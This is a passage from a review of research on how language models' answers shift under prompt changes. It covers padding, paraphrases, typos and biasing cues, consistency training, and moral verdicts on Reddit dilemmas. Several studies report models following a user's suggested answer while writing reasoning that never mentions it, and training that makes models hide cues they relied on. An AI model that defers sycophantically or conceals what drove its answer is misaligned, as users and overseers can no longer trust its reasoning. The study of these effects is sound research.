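|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
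| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Testing with only one kind of perturbation can badly overstate a model's robustness. Llama 3.1 8B appeared perfectly robust to paraphrases but not to padding, while GPT-5 appeared almost perfectly robust to padding but not to paraphrases. All three kinds of paraphrase also raised the accuracy of both Llama 3.1 models by between 1.8 and 3.2 points, an improvement that the zeros in the results do not show.

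Taking the worst result in each family makes large families look more damaging, and the word-level family has six perturbations while the others have three. Suppose no perturbation had any effect and each score varied at random with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the worst of three results would still be a loss of 0.85 points, and the worst of six a loss of 1.27. But family size can't explain Claude's profile, because its average loss was 3.2 points over all six word-level edits and 0.1 over the three paraphrases.

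Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the six tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% intervals for the loss are far apart, at 15.1 to 28.5 points for padding and 0 to 1.1 for paraphrasing. For GPT-5 they overlap almost completely, at 0 to 10.9 for padding and 0.7 to 12.4 for paraphrasing, so its profile is much less certain. GPT-5's losses are also strangely even. It lost at least 3.5 points under each of the 12 perturbations other than padding, including extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1. GPT-5 may be sensitive to almost any change inside the prompt, or something else may have differed between those runs and the rest.

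### Does one ranking predict another?

If robustness were a single general quality, the models that lost the least accuracy under padding would tend to lose the least under paraphrasing. The next table ranks the eight models separately for each perturbation, with 1 for the smallest loss. Every paraphrase raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models, so they are ordered by the size of their smallest gain.

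| Model | Rank, padding | Rank, paraphrasing | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 2 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 124, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 124) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = −0.48

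A value of −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. With only eight models, a correlation this far from zero would turn up by chance about one time in four, so this result isn't evidence that robustness to padding makes a model worse at handling paraphrases. Removing just GPT-5 changes the correlation to −0.21.

This is also the most negative correlation among the six pairs of families. The most positive is 0.38, between word-level edits and paraphrasing, and the average of all six is 0.02. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation for any one pair, but these results show no sign of a strong general tendency to be robust.

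A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models by plain accuracy in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks changed it most, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 between the original order and the new one. Extra spaces around punctuation changed it least, with a correlation of 0.91.

### Inside the families

The perturbation families are rather loose groupings. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, but adding five spaces lowered it by only 3.6 and five line breaks by 3.3. Qwen 3 8B lost 16.5 points with quotation marks and none with spaces, while Qwen 3 32B lost more with spaces than with quotation marks. So robustness to one kind of padding doesn't guarantee robustness to another, even though only the added character differs.

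The results also depend on whether the prompt includes solved examples. Paraphrasing raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 1.9 to 2.4 points without solved examples but lowered it by 3.3 to 4.3 points with them. Typos lowered Qwen 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points in one setting and 18.3 in the other.

Tramèr and Boneh found that blending two kinds of image perturbation could do more damage than either alone. Romanou and colleagues found something similar with text. When they applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions, Qwen 3 8B lost up to about 45% accuracy, far more than from any single perturbation. The order of the pair also mattered.

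In two further tests, models had to write out an answer instead of choosing one. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, padding cut Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 53.8% to 49.2%. Augmentation lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11.3 points and raised Llama's by 11.8. On HumanEval, which tests programming, word-level edits reduced Llama's accuracy from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model was copying misplaced spaces from the prompt into its program, which then failed to run, so the drop does not show a collapse in ability. The check on meaning covered only the multiple-choice tests, and spacing matters more in code than in prose.

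Reasoning step by step before answering protected Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing the loss from the three most harmful word-level edits from 2.8 points to 2.4.

### Is it the model or the scoring?

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from the program that scores the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and how they asked for the answer. On five of the benchmarks, they compared two ways of scoring. The traditional methods look for an answer in a fixed format or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The alternative has another language model judge whether the response means the same as the correct answer.

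On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On mathematics problems, a traditional method worked just as well as the judge because the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation.

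Their human ratings limit that conclusion. People marked a model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for only 73% of questions overall, with 88% for short factual questions and 52% for GPQA. So the wording affected whether the model was right on about a quarter of questions. Average accuracy can still be almost constant if the gains and losses cancel out, as Tran found with swapped words.

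Hua and colleagues also changed only the template, so their result is little evidence about typos or altered questions, but it does cast doubt on some of the padding results. Romanou and colleagues told models to put their chosen letter inside an answer tag, and their program read nothing else. When the prompt had both solved examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, which is worse than guessing. A model that was merely confused about the question should do about as well as guessing, so many of its answers probably weren't in the tag. Some of its 21.6-point loss without examples may have the same cause. Leaving the answer out of the tag is still a failure to follow instructions, but a person reading the response might have found the right answer.

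Sampling noise may also inflate the estimate, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. Any variation between identical runs counts as a prompt effect, so they describe their estimate as an upper bound. In a rough calculation, the total variance at 77% accuracy is about 0.18, and a quarter of that, the variance between versions, is 0.045. For results that are either right or wrong, the chance that two randomly chosen versions disagree is twice that variance, or about 9%. The noise floors described earlier for models at temperature zero, the setting used for Claude, were below 3%. Those came from other models and tasks, but noise of that size would leave most of the effect intact.

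The variance split can err in the other direction too, because it ignores a change from one wrong answer to another.

### How mild is paraphrasing?

Paraphrasing did the least damage in Brittlebench for every model except GPT-5 and Qwen 3 4B. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier, since a language model tends to replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, which other models may process more easily. The gains for the two Llama 3.1 models fit this explanation, which Romanou and colleagues also suggest. They cite a 2024 study in which models consistently did worse when people had rewritten the instructions. The low losses therefore show robustness to GPT-4o's paraphrases, but paraphrases written by people might be harder.

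*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses from rewording. It tested 23 models on changes of vocabulary and changes of syntax separately. To produce the rewordings, Llama 3.3 70B either replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences while keeping their words, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones.

| Test | Average loss, vocabulary | Average loss, syntax |
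|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, finding answers in a passage (F1 score, %) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, following clinical guidelines (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues infer that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of language. Their MMLU example suggests a simpler explanation. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs", which the reworded version changes to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original answer is the name of a theory, so a student who had learned the theory might also hesitate over the reworded one.

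Other results also suggest that the rewording simply spoiled some of the questions. The 20 models that scored above 40% on the original MMLU each lost between 5.7 and 10.2 points, and their ranking hardly changed. On SQuAD, where the synonym program had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, changing the vocabulary did only slightly more harm than changing the syntax. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on the reworded MMLU, but only 0.8 across the six tests when Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o change the vocabulary of the questions. Kostić and colleagues do not report having people check that the meaning had survived.

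This study covers 23 models, which makes it a better test for a general tendency to be robust. In its MMLU results, the losses from vocabulary changes and syntax changes have a correlation of 0.79, but this falls to about 0.2 without three of the smallest models. Those three scored below 40% to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose under either kind of change. Differences in general ability therefore produced most of the correlation, much as they did when Taori and colleagues compared image models.

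*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports the opposite order for medical questions. Models coped well with synonyms but often failed when the syntax changed. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5, and its "syntactic" changes could include replacing phrases with similar ones. The two studies may disagree partly because they used the same names for different edits.

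### Why a typo can do more than a synonym

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for an explanation inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, that represents the text so far. For two prompts with the same meaning, they derive an approximate limit:

change in the log-probability of the answer ≤ slope × distance between the two hidden states

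The slope is how sharply the answer's log-probability changes with the hidden state. This closely resembles the bound that Dai and colleagues proved for image classifiers, where the loss under a new family of perturbations depends on how far apart those perturbations push two versions of the same input.

In an image classifier, the hidden states for pictures of the same thing generally move closer together from layer to layer, at least until the last few. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states for two equivalent prompts instead grew from almost zero to about 70. Forcing the two states to match at one layer made the model less sensitive to the choice of prompt, which is evidence that the distance contributes to the sensitivity.

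Typos produced the largest distances, followed by slips in spacing, punctuation or capitals, and then by synonyms. This is probably because language models read text in tokens, chunks that are often whole words. A typo breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, while a synonym usually replaces one familiar word with another. This fits the results for the open-weight models in Brittlebench, which all lost more performance to word-level edits than to paraphrases.

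A large distance allows the answer to change but doesn't force it to, and Liu and Chu's models had at most 4B parameters. Internal measures can also give conflicting results. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replacing 30% of tokens changed the generated text about as much as replacing 30% of words, but replacing tokens worsened the model's predictions considerably more.

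### Raising the severity step by step

A model's profile could depend on which severity the researchers chose, as the image experiments of Kang and colleagues showed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) therefore applied each perturbation family at up to five severities. It expanded 100 school arithmetic problems into 4,473 tests and ran four models on them. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, with heavily altered problems counting for more.

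| Perturbation | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and similar noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Changed layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

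GPT-4o mini handled typos fairly well but lost more than 20 points when the problem contained irrelevant sentences. Phi-4-mini showed the opposite pattern. This crossover is more informative than one model's uneven results, because it rules out the explanation that irrelevant sentences are simply harder than typos. If they were, they would have hurt both models more.

Golsefid also recorded the severity at which each model's accuracy first fell below 80% of its normal level. GPT-4o mini fell below that threshold at the lowest severity of irrelevant sentences, but typos never pushed it that low. Phi-4-mini fell below it at the second severity of typos, but never with irrelevant sentences. The contrast between the models therefore doesn't depend on which severity is chosen.

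The two stronger models withstood the first five families of perturbation at every severity. Better models may become more robust in general, or school arithmetic may be so easy for them that perturbations rarely matter. Claude Opus 4.5's losses on harder questions favour the second explanation, though both the model and the edits were different.

Conflicting instructions were the exception, with all four models falling below the 80% threshold at the highest severity, where the added text was presented as an order from an administrator. This may not count as a failure of robustness, since an instruction to do something else changes what the prompt asks for, and a model that follows it hasn't necessarily misunderstood the problem.

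## Training language models to ignore changes of prompt

Romanou and colleagues' audit of finished models gave no sign that language models robust to one family of prompt changes tend to be robust to others. But an audit can't show what happens when someone trains a model to ignore one family. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, ran that experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and their results are the strongest case of transfer. (A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

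### One trained cue and eight others

Chua and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and biasing cues, which push a model towards a particular answer without giving a good reason for it. Each kind of cue is a perturbation family. The training cue was a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B". Models often follow such suggestions and write reasoning in favour of B that never mentions them. Bias-augmented consistency training has three steps:

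1. Ask the model a question without a cue and record its response.
2. Add a suggestion of a randomly chosen option to the question.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

Training doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the target is whatever the model answered without the suggestion. The suggested option is sometimes correct, so training does not reward always avoiding it. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, using 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and varying its place in the prompt.

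They then tested the model on new sets of questions, with the trained cue and eight others. The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it. For the "Are you sure?" and order cues, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control is a copy of the model trained on its own recorded responses without any cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
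|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The same question earlier in the prompt, with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A black square that marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Examples in which good bets always win, then a good bet that loses | 34% | 33% | 25% |
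| A wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two texts that the model compares | 51% | 48% | 49% |

The average for the eight held-out cues fell from 43% to 27% with consistency training and to 38% in the control, so extra fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly a third of the improvement. For the black squares, it accounts for more than half. Consistency training still did better than the control on every held-out cue except order.

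All the cues except order add something to the conversation that points to a wrong answer or away from a right one. They otherwise differ a good deal, and how closely a cue resembled the trained one didn't predict how much its effect fell. Chua and colleagues thought the two most similar cues were the wrongly answered example and the planted earlier answer, since both state that some option is correct. The effect fell by 71% for the wrongly answered example but only 26% for the planted answer, and by 58% for the irrelevant fact, which doesn't recommend any option.

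They suggest that arguments remained effective because a model can copy a flawed step from an argument instead of simply settling on the option the argument favours. A change in order adds no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore.

Chua and colleagues also tested the trained model on ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions. They used entropy to measure how much its answers varied, with zero meaning that all ten agreed. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, the same as for the control. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 0.76, so there was room for improvement. Training the model to ignore a user's suggestion had made it less sensitive to several other cues, but not to rewording of the question.

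### New questions and new kinds of cue

A model trained to ignore changes of prompt can be tested on new examples of a kind of change it saw in training, such as a suggested answer attached to an unfamiliar question, or on a kind of change that was absent from training. Only the second test measures whether robustness carries over from one kind of change to another.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They trained models on questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested them on new examples of the same kind of cue in MMLU questions. They compared Chua and colleagues' method, which matches the model's responses with and without the cue, with activation matching, which trains the model's internal activity on the cued prompt to resemble its activity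 on the uncued one.

Both methods made four of Google's Gemma models resist the suggestion more often, by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86.0% of the time, and its rate rose to 89.2% with response matching and 86.7% with activation matching. The training therefore carried over to new questions, but the results don't show whether it would carry over to a different kind of cue.

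In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models to ignore arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on five cues from families held out of training. The test used very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Response matching weakened the effect of the trained cue in both models. It also lowered the average effect of the held-out cues in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in GPT OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. This was mainly because GPT OSS became more likely to keep a wrong answer planted in its own earlier turn.

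Imran and colleagues' own method, rate matching, lets the model write any reasoning and rewards it for choosing the cued option as often with the cue as without it. This lowered the held-out average in both models. Adding wrongly answered examples as a second training cue gave broadly similar results. These results are somewhat noisy because the researchers sampled only one answer to each version of a question and the models could rarely answer correctly.

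Response matching also made models less likely to mention a held-out cue in their reasoning when that cue changed their answer. This side effect carried over more reliably than the resistance did. It appeared even in GPT OSS, whose average sensitivity to held-out cues had not fallen. The recorded responses never mention a cue, so training on them also teaches models not to mention cues.

### Moving the cue

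Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared response, activation, rate and attention matching on the same data. Attention matching trains a model to distribute its attention over the question the same way with and without the cue. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that suggested an answer, then tested them on five other kinds of cue. Unlike Chua and colleagues, they had the models answer with only a letter, without reasoning.

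All four methods reduced the influence of the trained cue, but they had a smaller effect on the held-out cues. Response matching barely changed Llama's response to the held-out cues. Rate matching carried over best, but on Gemma much of its advantage came from a new tendency to answer D, which the model chose for 54% of questions that had no cue. A model that usually answers D will seem to resist any cue that names another letter.

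In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it after the answer options, most of the protection disappeared. On Llama, for example, activation matching removed 82% of the effect of cues placed before the options but only 17% of that of cues placed after them, even when the researchers compared cues that had been equally strong before training. Rewording the suggestion mattered much less, as long as it came before the options.

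Response matching with suggestions at four positions extended protection to the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved protection at the start. Chua and colleagues varied the position too, which may be one reason their training carried over better. But they also used a different model, more data and step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The training also made models ignore good suggestions. On questions that a model answered wrongly without a suggestion, a correct suggestion lost about as much influence as a wrong one. Ignoring all suggestions is right only if they carry no information, as when someone picks the suggested option at random. If users are often right, a model that ignores their suggestions is over-invariant.

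*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, found a possible reason for transfer between cues. It traced the influence of several kinds of cue to one small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. Gupta and colleagues checked whether these heads still mattered after consistency training by resetting them to the values they take without a cue. Resetting them corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

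Training had therefore left the shared route in use. With activation and attention matching, the change was mostly in earlier layers. Perhaps those methods mainly reduce the trained cue's effect on the shared route, so that other cues, or the same cue in another place, still affect it. That would explain why a shared mechanism did not produce strong transfer, but the evidence is indirect.

### Training on many phrasings

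A biasing cue adds something to a question, whereas rephrasing changes the whole prompt. For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Frederic Sadrieh trained two Llama and two Qwen models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written prompt templates. Sadrieh tested them on new questions from the same datasets with the same templates and, in a harder test, on 11 datasets with new tasks and templates.

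One of the methods added a consistency penalty, which increases the training loss when a model's predictions differ between phrasings of the same question. On the easier test, the penalty made both Llama models' predictions more consistent across phrasings than any other method did. This advantage didn't hold across models on the harder test. The penalty still gave Llama 3.1 8B the best accuracy and the steadiest answers, but both Qwen models did worse with it than after ordinary training on a single template. The harder test changes both the task and the phrasing, so it's unclear which change caused the failures.

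Training on more templates was more reliable. In the two smaller models, it generally raised accuracy and made answers vary less between phrasings, even on new tasks. The first few templates helped most. Choosing one especially good template did not work as well, and the best template for one model was often not the best for another.

Sadrieh also examined how the phrasings interact during training. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings of the same questions pushed in opposite directions on 57% of parameters. If five phrasings each pushed up or down at random, about 94% of parameters would have such a conflict, so the phrasings agreed far more than chance would predict. But averaging their gradients still reduced their size by about a fifth.

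To reduce the conflict, Sadrieh chose the direction with the larger total gradient for each parameter and averaged only the gradients that pointed that way. In the two smaller models, this roughly halved the variation between phrasings on new tasks. In the two 8B models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters, the method had no such advantage.

### Typos, synonyms and rewritten sentences

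Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned six programming models on instructions with altered characters, words or sentences. For most models trained on one kind of alteration, they report results only on that kind. They report results on the other kinds for only one model, the small StarCoderBase-1B. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programming problems it solved.

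| Fine-tuning data | Unaltered problems | Altered characters | Altered words | Altered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Unaltered | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Altered characters | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Altered words | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Altered sentences | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered instructions produced most of the improvement. Training on one family never raised accuracy on another by more than 0.9 points over that baseline, and often lowered it. With only 161 problems, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

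Liu and colleagues measure robustness by the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses, which makes the training look more effective than it was. After training on altered words, the model lost only 3.5% of its accuracy when words changed, compared with 13.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its normal accuracy was lower, and it solved fewer of the altered problems (16.5% compared with 18.4%). Taori and colleagues use a measure of relative robustness to avoid the same mistake with image models.

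In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their training method makes summaries more robust to typos, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases. They report transfer to other datasets, which doesn't show whether training on typos, for example, would help with paraphrases.

### When training seems to carry over

| Study | Trained on | New at test time | Result |
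|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Suggested answers | Eight other cues, and paraphrases | Helped with most cues, not with paraphrases |
| Imran and colleagues | Arguments for wrong answers | Five other cues | Depended on the model and method |
| Gupta and colleagues | Suggested answers before the question | Five other cues, and new positions | Weaker on other cues, usually poor after the options |
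| Liu and colleagues | One family of text edits | Two other families of edits | Little or no gain in one small model |
| Irpan and colleagues | Suggested answers | New questions | Helped |
| *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* | Several templates | New templates and tasks | More templates helped, the penalty was unreliable |
| Li and colleagues | Four kinds of text edit | New datasets | Helped |

The first four studies held out whole families, while the last three held out only new members of trained families. Transfer between families was mostly from one kind of cue to another. One possible explanation, inferred from these results, is that a single rule covers many cues: answer as if the added text weren't there. This rule works for a suggestion, an irrelevant fact or a misleading example. It doesn't help when a paraphrase rewords the whole question or when only the order of two texts changes,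 because there is no added text to ignore.

This explanation doesn't fit the planted earlier answer well. That answer is also added text, yet Chua and colleagues found that the training carried over to it only modestly, and in one of Imran and colleagues' models the training made its effect worse. Perhaps models that learn to discount what a user adds don't learn to discount what seems to be their own earlier answer.

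Variety within the trained family also seems to help. When Chua and colleagues trained on a single wording of the suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases, the average reduction on held-out cues fell from 37% to 20%. A model that has seen only one wording may learn to ignore that sentence rather than suggestions in general. Gupta and colleagues' models seem to have learned something similarly narrow about position.

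For image corruptions, Mintun and colleagues could often predict transfer by measuring how similarly a network represented the training and test images. None of these studies made an equivalent measurement for prompts.

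## How language models' moral verdicts respond to different kinds of change

Moral verdicts have no answer key, so studies of them count how often a verdict changes, not how often it is wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied several kinds of change to the same set of Reddit dilemmas described earlier, so their data can show whether a verdict that survives one kind also survives another.

### Eleven edits and three ways of asking

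They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each one. The models chose from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven edited versions of every post:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one.
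- Six persuasion cues added a remark meant to shift the blame. The narrator might express guilt, report that friends disapproved, or mention that the other person always behaves like this.
- Two point-of-view changes retold the story without any mention of the forum, once in the first person and once in the third person, about "the main person".

The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the edited posts, in addition to 35,268 on the originals, which each model judged three times.

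Protocol changes alter the request but not the story. Under the standard prompt, the model gives a verdict and then explains it. In one variation, the explanation comes first. In another, the instructions move to the system prompt, a separate message in which developers usually set up a model's task. In the last, the model receives the dilemma with no instructions, and a second model works out the verdict from the free-form advice.

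The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped. The protocol figures come from 100 unedited posts per model.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
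| Instructions in system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |
| Published noise floor | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |

Because of the mismatch described earlier, the published floor is too high to compare directly with the flip rates. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the comparable floor is at most two-thirds as high, or about 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect on GPT-4.1, but any effect on DeepSeek can't be distinguished from noise.

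### Stable under nine edits, unstable under two

The study's headline result is that for 37.9% of dilemmas, the verdict held under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. This figure appears only in the abstract, and the body uses the same number for something unrelated. The figure is still plausible. In the body, 59.0% of dilemmas had no flips under surface edits, so 37.9% would mean that changing the point of view flipped nearly two-thirds of those.

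The same pattern is clearer when a model had initially blamed the narrator. Surface edits and persuasion cues each changed its verdict only about 9% of the time, while changes of point of view did so 42.3% of the time. A test that used only surface edits and persuasion cues would have made these verdicts look stable.

Stability did carry over in one respect, as verdicts that stayed the same across repeated runs also flipped less often when Gemini edited the posts. The correlation between a model's variation across runs on the original post and its flip rate after edits ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, though the abstract gives higher values (0.37 to 0.71). Asking the same question several times is therefore an easy, if rather weak, way to find verdicts that other changes might flip.

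Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone changed most often, and those that blamed the other party changed least often. This ranking is more reliable than the published rates, which range from 8.9% to 54.0% and are too high to produce the overall average of 12.4%.

### GPT-4.1 and Claude change places

GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models when the point of view changed and the least steady when the instructions moved to the system prompt. Claude changed its verdict more often than GPT-4.1 under the change of point of view (22.8% against 17.2%) but far less often when the instructions moved (11% against 39%). With only 100 posts per model, GPT-4.1's 39% has a margin of error of about ten points, but chance can't explain the 28-point gap between the two models.

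The choice of posts could have made GPT-4.1 look less stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced the sample so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often, which brought in many cases that were borderline for that model. But GPT-4.1 flipped only 21% of its verdicts on the same 100 posts when it had to explain itself first, so something about the system-prompt version affected it more.

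GPT-4.1 may have reacted to a change in the wording of the instructions rather than to their placement in the system prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical, but their printed templates differ. The system-prompt version defines the verdicts more briefly and, for example, leaves out the explanation that "no one at fault" means nobody needs to be held accountable.

The models' ranking by steadiness also changes between the content families. The order under persuasion cues is the reverse of the order under point of view, though only two points separate the steadiest model from the least steady under persuasion cues. The order for explanation-first prompts matches the order for point of view, except that GPT-4.1 and Claude are swapped. With four models, neither pattern is strong evidence about models in general.

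Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than the content. The comparison isn't quite fair, because balancing the protocol sample made the most stable verdict, that the other party is to blame, much rarer. This verdict made up 55.6% of models' verdicts on the full set of posts, but only a quarter of GPT-4.1's verdicts in the protocol sample. The same content changes would presumably have flipped more than 12.4% of verdicts in that sample.

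### A cup of Earl Grey

In one dilemma, the narrator's girlfriend, who becomes very anxious whenever she drinks caffeine, asks the narrator to make her a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asks whether she is sure and tries to gently dissuade her, and she gets upset because she feels judged. At the end of the post, the narrator asks whether it was wrong to question her decision. Three models returned the verdict that no one was at fault, and the fourth returned the verdict that the girlfriend was.

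Gemini then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The researchers designed this edit to help the narrator, but three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. In its explanation, Claude now described the narrator as "paternalistic", and Qwen used the words "judgmental and unsupportive". Of the 26 verdict flips recorded for this dilemma, 24 changed whether the narrator was blamed at all.

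Adding self-justification to the narrator's account raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points overall. Adding a remark that friends disapproved raised it by 4.3 points.

Whether the models made a mistake depends on what they were judging. A sentence written afterwards can't change whether the narrator should have said those things about the tea. But it is some evidence of how considerately the narrator treats the girlfriend, because the original question showed that the narrator was open to being wrong, and the edit removed that sign.

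Other persuasion edits removed evidence more plainly. Gemini's editing instructions were to delete any statement that contradicted the new remark, and in one post it cut "I felt bad for blowing up", a sign of remorse, which matters on many views of blame. Friends' opinions and repeated bad behaviour are also information, though a sentence of hearsay is weak evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat persuasion cues separately from surface and point-of-view edits, after which they thought it reasonable to expect the same verdict.

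Even a surface edit could remove relevant information. In one example, Gemini deleted the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight from a dilemma about body image, and at least three models changed their verdicts.

### Does a new narrator change the case?

The point-of-view result matters most for the question of transfer, but it is the hardest to interpret. Gemini was instructed to keep the activities, settings and relationships the same. The two reviewers found the core conflict intact in every edited post they checked, but they agreed much less about which posts had unintended changes. One marked 19 of the 100 posts and the other marked 8, and their rate of agreement implies that only one post was marked by both.

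Both point-of-view versions also removed all forum language, and the models judged them using different labels, such as "Not_At_Fault" instead of the forum's abbreviations. The first-person version kept the original narrator but still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Changing the narrator therefore seems to add only about six percentage points to the effect of the rest of the rewrite. Posts on this forum usually end with the other party being blamed, so the forum's language may itself push models towards that verdict, although the study didn't test this separately.

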